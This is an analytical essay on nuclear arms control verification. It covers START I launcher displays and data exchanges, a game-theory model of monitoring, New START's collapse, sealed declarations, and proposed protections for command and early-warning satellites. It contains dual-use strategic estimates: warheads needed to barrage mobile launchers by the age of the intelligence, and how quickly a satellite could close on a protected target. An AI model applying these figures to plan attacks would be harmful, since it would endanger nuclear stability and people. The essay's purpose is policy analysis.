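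To make up for this, each side could ask the other to display some of its road-mobile launchers. The other side then had to open the roofs of the garages and park the launchers beside them or halfway out. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it, so the launchers stood in view for at least six hours. A request could cover only one base and no more than a tenth of the country's road-mobile launchers, so an attacker who exploited a display would have caught at most a tenth of that force in the open. Each side could make seven requests a year and could not pick the same base more than twice.

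Much of the counting took place elsewhere. Inspectors could watch the exits of factories that made mobile missiles, and every such missile carried a unique serial number. After an exercise in which launchers dispersed, inspectors could visit the base and check that the launchers present and those still away added up to the declared total. None of this required anyone to follow a launcher through the forest. (START I also required notice of some movements, and the danger of such notices depends on how old the information is.)

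New START dropped deployment areas from the exemption. This may have changed little, because the treaty's articles no longer divided the country into such areas.

The barrage formula for submarines shows why the frequency of images matters so much. Suppose a launcher starts from the centre of a circular deployment area of the maximum size, about 200 kilometres in radius, and drives at 40 kilometres an hour. The attacking missile takes half an hour to arrive, and each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres.

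| Attacker's latest information | Radius to cover (km) | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|---|
| An image one day old | 200 (the whole area) | 1,600 |
| An image four hours old | 180 | 1,300 |
| An image 48 minutes old | 52 | 108 |
| Tracking until the attacker fires | 20 | 16 |
| Tracking until the warhead arrives, with its aim corrected | under 5 | 1 |

These numbers are too high for real terrain, because heavy trucks can use only roads and bridges that can carry them, but the pattern would still hold. A treaty inspector counting a country's launchers needs only one good image every few weeks, taken when the launchers are at base. Such images are almost useless to an attacker once the launchers have left. Images every 48 minutes add little to the inspector's count, but they cut the number of warheads an attacker needs by more than 90%.

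AI makes the count easier and more reliable, but shortens the time between taking an image and acting on it. When START I entered into force, analysts would have struggled to turn a six-hour display into target coordinates before it ended. They could do so easily now, so limiting the display to a tenth of the force matters more.

### Coe and Vaynman's condition

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the paradox as a game between two rivals. One might secretly build weapons, and the other wants to know if it does. The builder can stay closed, leaving the watcher to rely on its own spies and satellites, or it can open up by admitting inspectors, handing over data, or carrying out some activities without concealment. Opening up makes cheating easier to catch, but may also show the watcher how to attack.

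The watcher has to detect cheating often enough to deter it. Let τ be the chance of catching a cheat in a given period, and λ the chance that secret arming succeeds in that period. Arming costs k and brings a gain of G if it works. S is the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses on discovery. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a country will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected penalty. The cheat loses the reward if the new weapons work, because the watcher then learns of them, or if the watcher catches it beforehand. The right side is the expected gain. The watcher needs a chance of detection of at least τ_min, which is one in three if λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 30 and k is 1, and about 65 per cent if λ rises to 0.15 because the builder can arm faster.

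There is also a maximum, τ_max. Beyond this level of openness, the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. An agreement that relies on openness is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

If the watcher's own satellites and spies already reach τ_min, the builder does not have to allow any additional monitoring. If monitoring revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could monitor more closely. So in this theory, the side effects of monitoring prevent agreements more than distrust does.

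The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles is the paper's best case for testing the model, because it dealt with mobile missiles. Satellites could count silos, but these missiles were small and their launchers could move at night, so neither country could get the minimum transparency needed for verification (τ_min) on its own. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials thought inspectors would use them to study other Soviet weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that made stealth and radar equipment. The CIA recommended having no inspections. The most transparency the two countries could accept (τ_max) was less than τ_min.

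After the talks resumed in 1985, American engineers found a way to monitor more closely while revealing fewer secrets. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, and their first stages looked the same. The Americans proposed stationing inspectors at the plant's gate with a scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's canister. The inspectors could then tell the two types apart without learning how the SS-25 worked. The Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both governments judged that the chance of detection was high enough and the risk to their secrets acceptable.

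This fits the theory, although nobody measured either threshold. Coe and Vaynman infer them from what officials believed at the time, and Soviet beliefs changed partly for political reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that the generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would embarrass the army without helping an enemy. A new scanner might have achieved little under Gorbachev's predecessors. Vaynman has since given political changes a larger role. Her recent book argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can itself make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

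The model also needs adjusting before it can apply to satellites. Coe and Vaynman assume that the watching state has satellite images with or without a deal, so they expect better sensors to make agreements easier. They point out that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 while a similar one succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. This reasoning holds for silos, but satellites that can follow a mobile launcher also make an attack on it more likely to succeed, even if inspectors never visit. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) accepts that small satellites and AI do not always make arms control easier.

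A promise not to jam satellites or hide from them also makes a country more open, because the country gives up defences it could otherwise use. That promise alone can push openness past τ_max. It did not do so in 1991 because satellites passed over too rarely to track a launcher. With dozens of passes a day, a country making the same promise would give up much more protection.

### Which satellites to protect

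The wider rule that Gottemoeller suggests in *The Standstill Conundrum* would cover "ubiquitous sensors", large networks of sensors on satellites and other platforms, with AI to analyse the data. Companies own many of the satellites, and it was never clear how far a rule protecting "national" means covered them. There are good reasons to include them. New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* credits private satellite images with real effects on arms control. A government can publish a commercial photograph of a suspected violation without revealing what its spy satellites can see, and other countries can buy their own photograph to check it.

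Large commercial satellite networks pass overhead very often, giving an attacker the frequent coverage it needs. If a treaty protected these networks, a country with mobile missiles would be promising not to interfere with the satellites most likely to find them. Widening the ban on concealment would be even worse. Inflatable decoys and false heat sources work by fooling image-recognition software, so a rule that protected AI-processed sensing from deception could outlaw them. The drafters could avoid some of these problems by forbidding anyone to destroy or permanently damage an imaging satellite, while letting a country use decoys and temporary jamming to hide its launchers on its own territory.

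A narrower rule would protect only satellites used for verification. Each side might register a few of them and publish their orbits. The inspected country would know when they were due overhead, could keep its launchers hidden the rest of the time, and would show some launchers on request, much as under START I. But the same camera can serve both treaty inspectors and targeting officers, and outsiders can't tell who receives the images. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) discuss the general difficulty of verifying limits on a technology's military use when its civilian and military uses look alike.

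To keep verification from helping either side find targets, Coe and Vaynman suggest letting a third party do the monitoring and report only whether each side has complied. An international body could operate the registered satellites and delete the images after each count. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out, and the record of such bodies is poor. The CIA penetrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

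Another problem with a narrow rule is that governments may seem to accept attacks on any satellite the rule does not protect. Agreed keep-out zones, which analysts usually propose for warning satellites, would not help much here, because a jammer on the ground does not need to go near its target.

The remaining option is to protect periodic imaging and restrict persistent tracking. Each side might accept a few passes a day over its missile areas and promise not to build or use a network that could keep a launcher continuously in view. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* expects negotiators to concentrate on capabilities that both threaten the survivability of nuclear forces and can be monitored well enough for mutual restraint. Persistent tracking threatens survivability, but it can be monitored only in part. Anyone with a good telescope or radar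 can count satellites and work out how often they pass, but can't tell where a satellite is pointing its sensor or what software does with the data. A government could also assemble a tracking system by buying images from several networks, none of which could track launchers continuously on its own. A cap on what the sensors can do would be even harder to verify.

The START I approach holds up better than any of these on its own, because much of it depends on what the watched country does. The host may hide its launchers in the field but must show a tenth of them at their bases when asked, and it can do both without knowing what its rival's software can do. The rival can still count the launchers, and the host can hide them better if tracking improves. A modern version would have to specify which kinds of jamming were allowed. It would also have to keep jammers well away from the satellites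 that warn of nuclear attack, since a government that lost sight of the other side's missile fields in a crisis might fear that a launch was coming.

### Russian and Chinese objections

Moscow has long suspected that verification helps an adversary find targets. American officials concluded in 1963 that the main Soviet worry about inspection was that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and improve an American counterforce strike. The concern persisted in 1991, when the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the coordinates and site diagrams of its nuclear facilities out of the published START I data, even though the United States did not normally classify the same information about its own facilities.

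Russia has a newer objection to protecting commercial satellites. In October 2022, after Ukraine had widely used Western companies' satellites, a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that such "quasi-civilian" systems might be a legitimate target for retaliation. Russia is unlikely to agree to protect a network it regards as part of an enemy's army, and a rule that lapsed in wartime would be of little use in the crisis before a war.

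China has never joined an arms treaty with the United States like START I. The closest it has come is signing the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits interference with national technical means of verification (NTM) but has not entered into force. A promise to leave satellites alone would also be a less even bargain for Beijing than it was for Moscow in 1972. Satellites are of little help in finding American missile submarines, but they threaten the mobile launchers on which China relies, so the promise would expose Chinese forces much more than American ones. But American forces depend heavily on satellites for other purposes, and Washington might accept limits on tracking in exchange for their safety.

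The usual reply is that monitoring also reassures. A rival that can't see a country's forces may plan for the worst and build a larger arsenal, and openness can prevent this. In a crisis, satellite images of launchers parked in their garages can show a country that the other side is not preparing to fire. If the satellites failed at that moment, the country could not tell whether the launchers were still there.

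Images do not always have this effect. In 2021, photographs of China's new silo fields led many experts to wonder whether Beijing was rushing to match the American and Russian arsenals. The photographs showed the silos but not how many would hold missiles. China could have calmed some of those fears by opening a sample of silos to view, with little military risk, since an attacker already knew where they were. Exposing its mobile launchers in the field would be much riskier. Reassurance also needs far fewer images than targeting does, so Beijing and Moscow could accept the argument for a few satellite passes a day and still have strong reason to reject continuous tracking.

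## Treaty data exchanges and the risk of revealing missile locations

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries or whether a launcher is the same one that left another base last month. The START treaties filled such gaps by requiring each government to give the other information about its forces. Some of that information described targets, and its value to an attacker depended mainly on whether the weapon could move and how old the information was.

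### What the two treaties required

The *START Treaty Notification Protocol* (U.S. Department of State) required each side to send a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and the places where it kept them, within 30 days after START I took effect. Each side then had to send a full update every six months and report most changes within five days, giving the date, the place and, for a mobile missile, the serial number.

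New START kept this pattern but gave a serial number to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. According to *New START ABA*, an official American analysis of the treaty, warhead numbers were exempt from the five-day rule, so the two sides exchanged them only in the six-monthly updates. Each side could check the other's declarations with up to 18 inspections a year.

The databases gave coordinates for silos, airfields and submarine bases. Satellites had already photographed these places, so the exchange gave military planners little new information about where to aim. Both treaties still kept the coordinates from the public, which protected the sites against outsiders with poorer intelligence.

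Bombers can move between known airfields. Under START I, a government had to report a bomber's visit to another base only if the visit lasted more than 24 hours, and it then had eight more hours to do so. New START did not force Russia to park its bombers in the open, contrary to what some commentators claimed after Ukraine's drones hit Russian bombers in June 2025. The treaty allowed shelters against the weather, and only bombers that had been cut up had to stay visible to satellites, for 60 days.

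Road-mobile missiles needed more careful rules. START I let their launchers leave the small restricted areas around their garages for three purposes, each with its own notice:

- **Routine movements** within the larger deployment area required no notice at all.
- **Relocations** to another base or facility required notice at least 24 hours ahead, with the point of departure and the destination. Within 48 hours of arrival, the owner also had to report where the launcher had been at least once every four days while it was outside its deployment area.
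- **Exercise dispersals**, in which launchers left their bases together, required notice within 18 hours after they began. The other side could not inspect the bases involved or ask for displays there until the exercise ended.

Relocation notices were the riskiest of these because they gave a launcher's destination. The treaty limited the danger by allowing no more than 15 per cent of the road-mobile force, or five launchers if that was more, to be outside their restricted areas for relocation at the same time.

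In a crisis, either government could suspend most of these exchanges by declaring an operational dispersal. It could then send every mobile launcher, missile submarine and bomber away from its base for as long as it liked. It could also stop inspections, displays and nearly all notices, though it still had to give notice of missile test flights. It had to tell the other side about the dispersal and give its reasons within 18 hours of the start. Suspending the exchanges cut off information when an attacker would want it most, but the sudden halt might also have looked like preparation for war. New START's articles contain no right to suspend exchanges in this way, although its protocol let a party temporarily exempt sites from inspection in exceptional cases.

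Neither treaty required a government to report where its missile submarines were patrolling. The databases listed each submarine under its home base, even while it was in a shipyard for overhaul. *New START ABA* explains that this kept inspectors out of shipyards, where the owner could not adequately hide sensitive equipment. Satellites could count the submarines in port instead. START I made this easier by banning underground shelters for submarines and allowing no more than two in dry dock near each base. A five-day notice that a submarine had loaded missiles might still have indicated that it would soon sail, but a satellite watching the pier could have provided the same warning.

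### How fast a launcher's position goes out of date

If a launcher can travel at speed v, then after time t it could be anywhere within a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

Doubling the age of the information therefore quadruples the area to search. The table applies this to a launcher that can average 40 kilometres an hour. The last column adds the half-hour an intercontinental missile would take to arrive.

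| Age of the information | Area the launcher could have reached (sq km) | Area by the time a missile arrives (sq km) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 1,700 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 11,300 |
| 5 hours | 126,000 | 152,000 |
| 1 day | 2.9 million | 3.0 million |

Launchers need suitable roads, so the areas they can actually reach are smaller. START I also required a launcher on a routine movement to stay inside its deployment area, which could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres. The launcher could have reached any part of such an area from the centre in about five hours, so information older than that would not have narrowed the search. A delay of 18 or 48 hours was therefore far longer than needed to protect a moving launcher.

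The same delay matters little to a treaty inspector, because the number of launchers changes slowly. A report that a missile was at a particular base on 1 March still helps an inspector check the total in April.

Delayed reporting protects a launcher only if the launcher moves before the report arrives. A launcher parked in a forest clearing for three days will still be there when the other side receives a day-old report. If a treaty requires field positions at all, it should let the owner move the launcher before reporting where it was. START I allowed this during relocations by requiring the owner to report positions along the route only after the launcher had arrived.

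### Rounding, totals and samples

A government can also make the information it shares less precise. START I's notification protocol allowed coordinates to be rounded to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. If rounding made two sites look the same, the other side could ask for enough detail to tell them apart. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so a rounded position could be wrong by more than 900 metres. An error that large would have made an attack on a hardened silo fail if the attacker had no better source, but satellites can now supply an exact position.

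Rounding to a minute would not protect a launcher in the field, because a nuclear warhead that misses by a kilometre would still destroy it. The owner would have to round much more coarsely, for example to a degree. At Moscow's latitude, a box one degree on each side covers about 7,000 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, an attacker would need roughly 90 warheads to cover the box. An inspector could still use the report to confirm that the launcher was in the correct deployment area.

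Countries can declare how many missiles they have without revealing where any of them are. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, proposed that the United States and Russia confidentially declare, twice a year, how many cruise missiles and non-nuclear gliding missiles they had deployed at sea. The figures would reduce the temptation to plan for the worst case without revealing what any one ship carried. But each side would find it difficult to check the other's total without inspecting some of its ships.

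Sampling lets a country check its rival's declarations while exposing only part of the rival's force at any one time. Suppose a country declares ten road-mobile launchers at each of ten bases and hides extra launchers at one of them. Under START I, its rival could make seven requests a year to see road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile missiles or bombers. If it used all seven on road-mobile launchers at different bases, it would have a 70 per cent chance of choosing the base with the extra launchers, or 93 per cent if the country was cheating at two bases. This assumes that satellites would notice if the country drove the extra launchers away during the 12 hours it had to prepare. The evidence builds up over the year, so it is of less use to an attacker, who has to find most of the force on the same day.

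### What AI could learn from old records

Old positions can become useful again if launchers return to them. An analyst might combine years of notices with base layouts, satellite images and intercepted signals to learn which roads crews prefer, how long they stay out and where they hide.

Suppose ten launchers share 200 hiding places, spaced so that each place needs its own warhead. If the crews use all the places equally, an attacker with 20 warheads would destroy one launcher on average. If the records show that each launcher spends 80 per cent of its time at the same 20 places, aiming the warheads there would destroy eight on average. Learning a force's habits could therefore make an attack much more damaging, but the chance of destroying the whole force would be only about 11 per cent, assuming that each crew chooses independently.

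Software can already recognise vehicles in satellite images, and old movement data can reveal habits even after a company has combined many people's records. In January 2018, researchers noticed that the fitness company Strava's public map of exercise routes showed where soldiers ran and patrolled at military bases. But nobody has publicly shown that AI can use treaty records to predict where a nuclear missile launcher will be, and launcher crews know that a rival is looking for them, unlike the soldiers on Strava's map.

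The START I records would also reveal little about patrols, because they include no notices of routine road movements. They do contain positions from relocations and the locations of some launchers that failed to return after exercises, but an analyst would learn much more about patrol habits from satellites and intercepted radio signals.

The records might be more useful for training software to recognise launchers. The two sides exchanged photographs and measurements of their weapons and showed real launchers in the open. Images taken during a display can be labelled reliably, which is hard to do when the other side uses decoys. This use is plausible, but there is no public evidence that either government has tried it.

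A treaty could require both sides to delete old notices, but neither could verify that the other had kept no copies. It would be safer not to collect field positions at all. Crews can also choose hiding places at random, which in the example above would cut the average loss from eight launchers back to one. This works only if there are enough suitable roads and clearings, and enough money to keep crews moving between them.

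### China's case for secrecy

China publishes neither the size of its arsenal nor the locations of its missiles. In papers for meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has argued that openness must not reduce any country's security and that each state should decide how much to disclose according to its circumstances. It says that a country's intentions matter more than how many weapons it has, and presents its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as openness about its intentions. It also wants the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals, to make deep cuts first.

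Li Bin, a physicist and arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, has argued that uncertainty about the size of China's force helps to deter an attack. An American planner who has located 100 launchers cannot be sure that there is no 101st. If China declared 100, the planner would know when the search was complete. This disclosure is less risky for a country with a large force, because finding all of its launchers is much harder.

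The argument is sound, but it applies only to an attacker who has found nearly everything. If the planner has located 60 launchers and China declares 100, the planner learns that 40 are still hidden, and an attack looks worse. Without the declaration, the planner might believe that the 60 were the whole force. China's leaders cannot know which situation they are in because they do not know how much the United States has found.

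Secrecy can also lead a rival to plan for the worst and build extra weapons, which can then threaten the force that secrecy was meant to protect. Beijing could reduce the guesswork by announcing a range, such as 80 to 120 mobile launchers, instead of an exact number. This would set an upper limit but leave an attacker unsure whether any launchers had survived a strike.

Acton and his co-authors suggest a less direct approach, in which China and the United States would stop producing material for nuclear weapons and confidentially tell each other how much they hold. These declarations would indicate the maximum number of warheads each country could build without revealing where the warheads are. Acton and his colleagues admit that nobody could fully verify the declarations and that the arrangement would benefit Washington more than Beijing. They therefore propose including it in a package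 that gives China something in return.

### What stopped in 2023 and what ended in 2026

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending participation in New START. He accused the West of wanting to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and "to get to our nuclear sites". Two months earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases. Those airfields were easy to find without treaty data, but the attacks made it harder for Moscow to invite American inspectors to them.

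A State Department fact sheet that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints sets out how the exchanges broke down.

| Exchange | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inspections | They stopped in 2020. Russia exempted its sites in August 2022, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. |
| Notices of changes and movements | Russia stopped sending them on 28 February 2023, and the United States on 1 June. |
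| Six-monthly databases | Neither side sent the update due on 30 March 2023. |
| Flight-test data | Russia refused to meet to agree how many launches to cover, and the United States would not supply data alone. |
| Notices of missile launches and major exercises | The United States continued to send them under separate agreements of 1988 and 1989. |

The United States said that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia still owed it the information. In May 2023 the United States published its own totals for launchers and warheads, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired, but his offer did not include data or inspections. The legal duty to exchange data ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so the two countries would need a new agreement to restore the exchanges.

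Military planners on both sides lost little of the information they needed to target fixed sites, because silos and bases have not moved. Treaty monitors lost much more, because without inspections neither government can look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads, which satellites cannot see. That count was among the most useful facts for verification, and it did not help an attacker find the missile.

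### Launch notices and sealed declarations

The 1988 US-Soviet agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including its planned date, launch area and impact area. For a missile fired from a submarine, the notice need only name a quarter of an ocean, or a smaller sea or bay, as the launch area. This helps warning crews recognise the test but is too vague to help an adversary find the submarine.

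Acton and his colleagues proposed extending launch notifications to a three-way agreement among China, Russia and the United States. In 2020 China had an agreement with Russia but none with the United States, and no state had promised to give notice of tests of missiles that glide for much of their flight. The existing agreements also left out many shorter-range missiles. The proposed agreement would cover all space launches, as well as tests of ballistic and gliding missiles from land, sea or air that met agreed conditions. The proposal has become more relevant as China develops an early-warning system that could let it fire before incoming missiles arrive, because the system's operators could mistake an American test for an attack. Britain, France and the United States called for launch notifications in May 2026.

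Acton and his colleagues argue that advance notice of a missile test would add little to the intelligence each country can already collect, even if it helped a rival position ships and aircraft to spy on the test. Observing a missile at an announced time and place would not show the rival where the rest of the force was hidden.

A launch notice also has to reach the crews who operate early-warning radars. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it planned to launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack.

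A sealed declaration could allow more detailed checks of mobile missiles. Each day, a government would record where its launchers were and run the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. It would give its rival the code and keep the record. If the rival later asked to see an entry, the government could not change it without producing a different code.

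The record would also need a secret random number too long for the rival to guess. Without it, a computer could quickly calculate the code for a launcher in every possible location and see which one matched, because a deployment area of 125,000 square kilometres contains only 12.5 million squares 100 metres wide. Each launcher's entry would need its own code and random number, so that the government could open one without revealing the others.

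Several weeks later, the rival could ask the government to open a few entries, then compare them with old satellite images. It could also start with an image of a launcher and ask for the matching entry. If no entry matched, the government would have to explain why it had not declared the launcher. This second check would not reveal a new position, but it would confirm that the vehicle in the image was not a decoy.

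Each opened entry would reveal a little more to the rival about where launchers are hidden, even after a long delay. A treaty could limit how many entries each side may open in a year and let the owner abandon a hiding place before revealing it. It could also restrict the records to launchers at their bases, where most counting under START I took place, and omit field positions.

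## Agreements not to attack nuclear command and early-warning systems

An attacker that could not find every hidden launcher might instead try to disable the command and warning systems that retaliation depends on. These systems offer far fewer targets. In Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021), James Acton and Thomas MacDonald explain that the United States would prefer to send a president's launch order by satellite and would also get its first warning of a nuclear attack from satellites. Russia uses satellites for both jobs but seems to depend on them less.

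A country might also attack these satellites only to weaken conventional forces, since most of them, and perhaps all, serve those forces too. Some American satellites carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. If Russia attacked one to disrupt a conventional campaign, it would also weaken American nuclear command, and Washington would struggle to distinguish the attack from the start of a nuclear strike. The first Trump administration's nuclear policy explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons in response to such an attack. Attacking Russia's warning satellites would be dangerous too, since Russia plans to be able to launch its missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. If it lost those satellites in a crisis, its leaders might think they had only minutes to decide whether to launch.

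Attacks on warning radars carry a similar risk. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. It might have reacted very differently if American aircraft had hit the same radar.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1989

During the arms talks that led to the 1972 treaties, American and Soviet delegates also discussed how to avoid an accidental war. The United States proposed that the two governments report interference with early-warning or command systems (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). The Soviet side wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft.

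The resulting accidents agreement took effect on 30 September 1971. Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately of "signs of interference" with missile warning systems or related communications, but only if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971). Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between the two capitals.

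Like the complaints commission of 1972, the article gives a government a way to ask about a failure before treating it as an attack, but it does not forbid interference. Even if the rival lied about its part in the failure, the exchange could still give the government more time. The article's wording covers any kind of interference, so it applies to hacking as well as jamming and sabotage.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities restricts interference with command networks only under narrow conditions. It came out of talks headed by military officers, which *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities* describes as a first. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) requires each side to take measures to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command networks in a way that could injure people or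 damage equipment. It defines interference as any action that would "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control forces. A unit that detects interference may radio the unit it suspects, on frequencies listed in an annex. If that unit finds that it is the cause, it must quickly stop.

These rules apply only in peacetime and only to forces operating near each other, so they cover a ship that jams another ship's radio but not a hacker on another continent. The agreement's definition of equipment leaves out spacecraft, so the rules also don't cover a satellite that closes in on another satellite. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* said the agreement dealt only with unintentional acts. The agreement also preserves the right of self-defence, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

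Both agreements are probably still in force. The 1971 agreement has no end date, and Alberque and his colleagues still described its duties in the present tense in May 2026. The evidence for the 1989 agreement is older. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed both as in force in January 2020, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's draft *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation*, published in December 2021, reaffirmed both. Neither agreement prohibits attacks on command systems during a war. In 1973 the two governments also promised not to use force against each other, but this gives command systems no special protection once fighting has begun.

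### Keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites

The most detailed proposal for protecting command satellites is in the Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021). It suggests that China, Russia and the United States make a political commitment, rather than a treaty, to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's in two kinds of high orbit.

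The United States keeps its nuclear communications satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they stay over the same point on the ground. Satellites in Molniya orbits spend most of their time over the Northern Hemisphere, at nearly 40,000 kilometres, and pass quickly over the Southern Hemisphere at a much lower altitude. Russia's warning satellites use Molniya orbits, while American warning satellites and a Russian communications network use both types of orbit. China has military communications satellites and at least one possible warning satellite in geostationary orbit, but outsiders do not know whether any of them has a nuclear role.

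Altitude already protects these satellites from most weapons. Lasers on the ground are too weak to damage them, and a missile fired from the ground would take hours to arrive, which might give the target time to move. The greater threat is another satellite that waits in a nearby orbit, then closes in to ram the target or fire at it. Nobody has carried out a destructive test at these heights, but Chinese, Russian and American satellites have all made close approaches to others. Satellites built for inspection or repair can make the same approaches, so negotiators would struggle to define a space weapon. A rule requiring all satellites to keep a minimum distance from these ones would avoid the need for a definition.

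Every year, each country would give the other two a confidential list of its government-owned satellites in the two orbits, which it could add to or remove from at any time. Each listed satellite would have a spherical keep-out zone 700 kilometres in radius. All government satellites of the three countries, listed or not, would have to respect these zones. The arrangement would not cover privately owned satellites or those of other countries.

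Operators sometimes need to move a satellite past others. A country could send one through a rival's zone if it:

- gave at least 24 hours' notice before the satellite reached the edge of the zone;
- kept it at least 250 kilometres from the protected satellite;
- made its time in the zone as short as possible;
- had no more than one satellite at a time inside any of that rival's zones.

Without the limit of one satellite, a country could announce several manoeuvres together and bring a weapon close to each of a rival's warning satellites.

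Two satellites in different Molniya orbits may also pass within 700 kilometres of each other without anyone steering them there. Neither owner would have to move its satellite, but each would have to notify the other at least 24 hours before the satellites came that close. An attack during such a pass would be difficult because the satellites may be moving very fast relative to each other.

Acton and his colleagues calculated that setting up the zones would have required only seven geostationary satellites to move in January 2021. Washington and Moscow could send the notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that they agreed to set up in 1987. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) note in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the centres can send messages unconnected with any treaty, and that staff test the line every two hours. China and the United States would have to create a similar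 channel.

### The warning time a zone would provide

A satellite on a fuel-saving path would take about a day to travel from the edge of a zone to its centre. It could get there in six hours by using as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. Acton and his colleagues think owners would want to check for intruders every two or three hours. If an attacker began the six-hour trip just after one check and the next came three hours later, the owner would find the intruder halfway to the centre and have three hours to work out what was happening and move the target.

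A faster attack is possible. Over a few hours the path is close to a straight line, so the extra speed an attacker needs is roughly the distance divided by the time:

v ≈ d / t

To cross 700 kilometres in two hours, an attacking satellite must change speed by about 100 metres per second, then by about the same amount again to stop beside its target, for a total of about 0.2 kilometres per second. Medium and large satellites begin service with enough fuel for total speed changes of 1 to 4 kilometres per second, so this crossing would use 5 to 20 per cent of that capacity. It could begin and end between two checks. An attacker would not need to brake if it meant to ram the target, or to reach the centre if its weapon worked at a distance. Six hours is therefore a reasonable estimate for an ordinary satellite, but a satellite built as a weapon could leave a rival much less time.

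The exception for announced manoeuvres also shortens the warning time. A satellite already 250 kilometres away could reach its target in about two hours at the speed of the six-hour crossing, though the target's owner would have had a day's notice and could watch the satellite continuously. Doubling the radius of the zones would double the warning time at any given speed, but it would have required about 15 satellites to move in 2021 instead of seven.

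Checking every two or three hours is demanding. A fixed telescope can see at most 45 per cent of the geostationary belt, so full coverage takes at least three sites spread around the world. Ordinary telescopes cannot see satellites in daylight or through cloud. Infrared telescopes can work by day, and sensors in orbit avoid the weather, though they cost more and cannot observe too close to the sun. Radars work at any hour, but their narrow view makes them better at following a known satellite than at searching for a missing one.

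In 2021 Acton and his colleagues thought the United States could already check compliance over most of the geostationary belt. Its known radars left a gap from roughly India to Vietnam, which held about 30 of the 100 Chinese, Russian and American satellites in that orbit. The researchers were less sure that Russia could monitor the zones, and least sure about China. Both countries have other reasons to improve their tracking, which they need to protect their own satellites and to aim weapons at other countries' satellites.

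### A promise not to target command satellites

In a December 2025 paper for RSIS, a Singapore research school, Simon Cleobury and Maÿlis Mennesson proposed a simpler commitment, in which the United States, Russia and China would promise not to target one another's command satellites. This would cover more kinds of attack than the keep-out zones, including missiles fired from the ground. One government could begin with a unilateral statement, like the United States' 2022 pledge to stop destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites. A joint statement might follow, perhaps backed by the UN Security Council. For the near future, Cleobury and Mennesson expect at most a declaration that recognises the danger and gives diplomats a reason to discuss it.

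One precedent cited for such agreements is a tacit Cold War agreement that neither superpower would target the other's nuclear infrastructure, but this is hard to reconcile with the decades American planners spent preparing for a disarming strike. A better precedent is the Moscow Declaration of 1994, in which Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin said that their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at targets by 30 May that year. Neither government could check that the other had complied, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. Russia Matters lists the declaration's current status as unclear. A country could reverse a promise not to attack early-warning satellites just as quickly, and its rivals would learn of the change only when it attacked.

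Governments also conceal which satellites have a nuclear role, so a rival might not know which ones it had promised to spare. The confidential lists Carnegie proposed would help. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an attack, since jamming a satellite for ten minutes is very different from destroying it.

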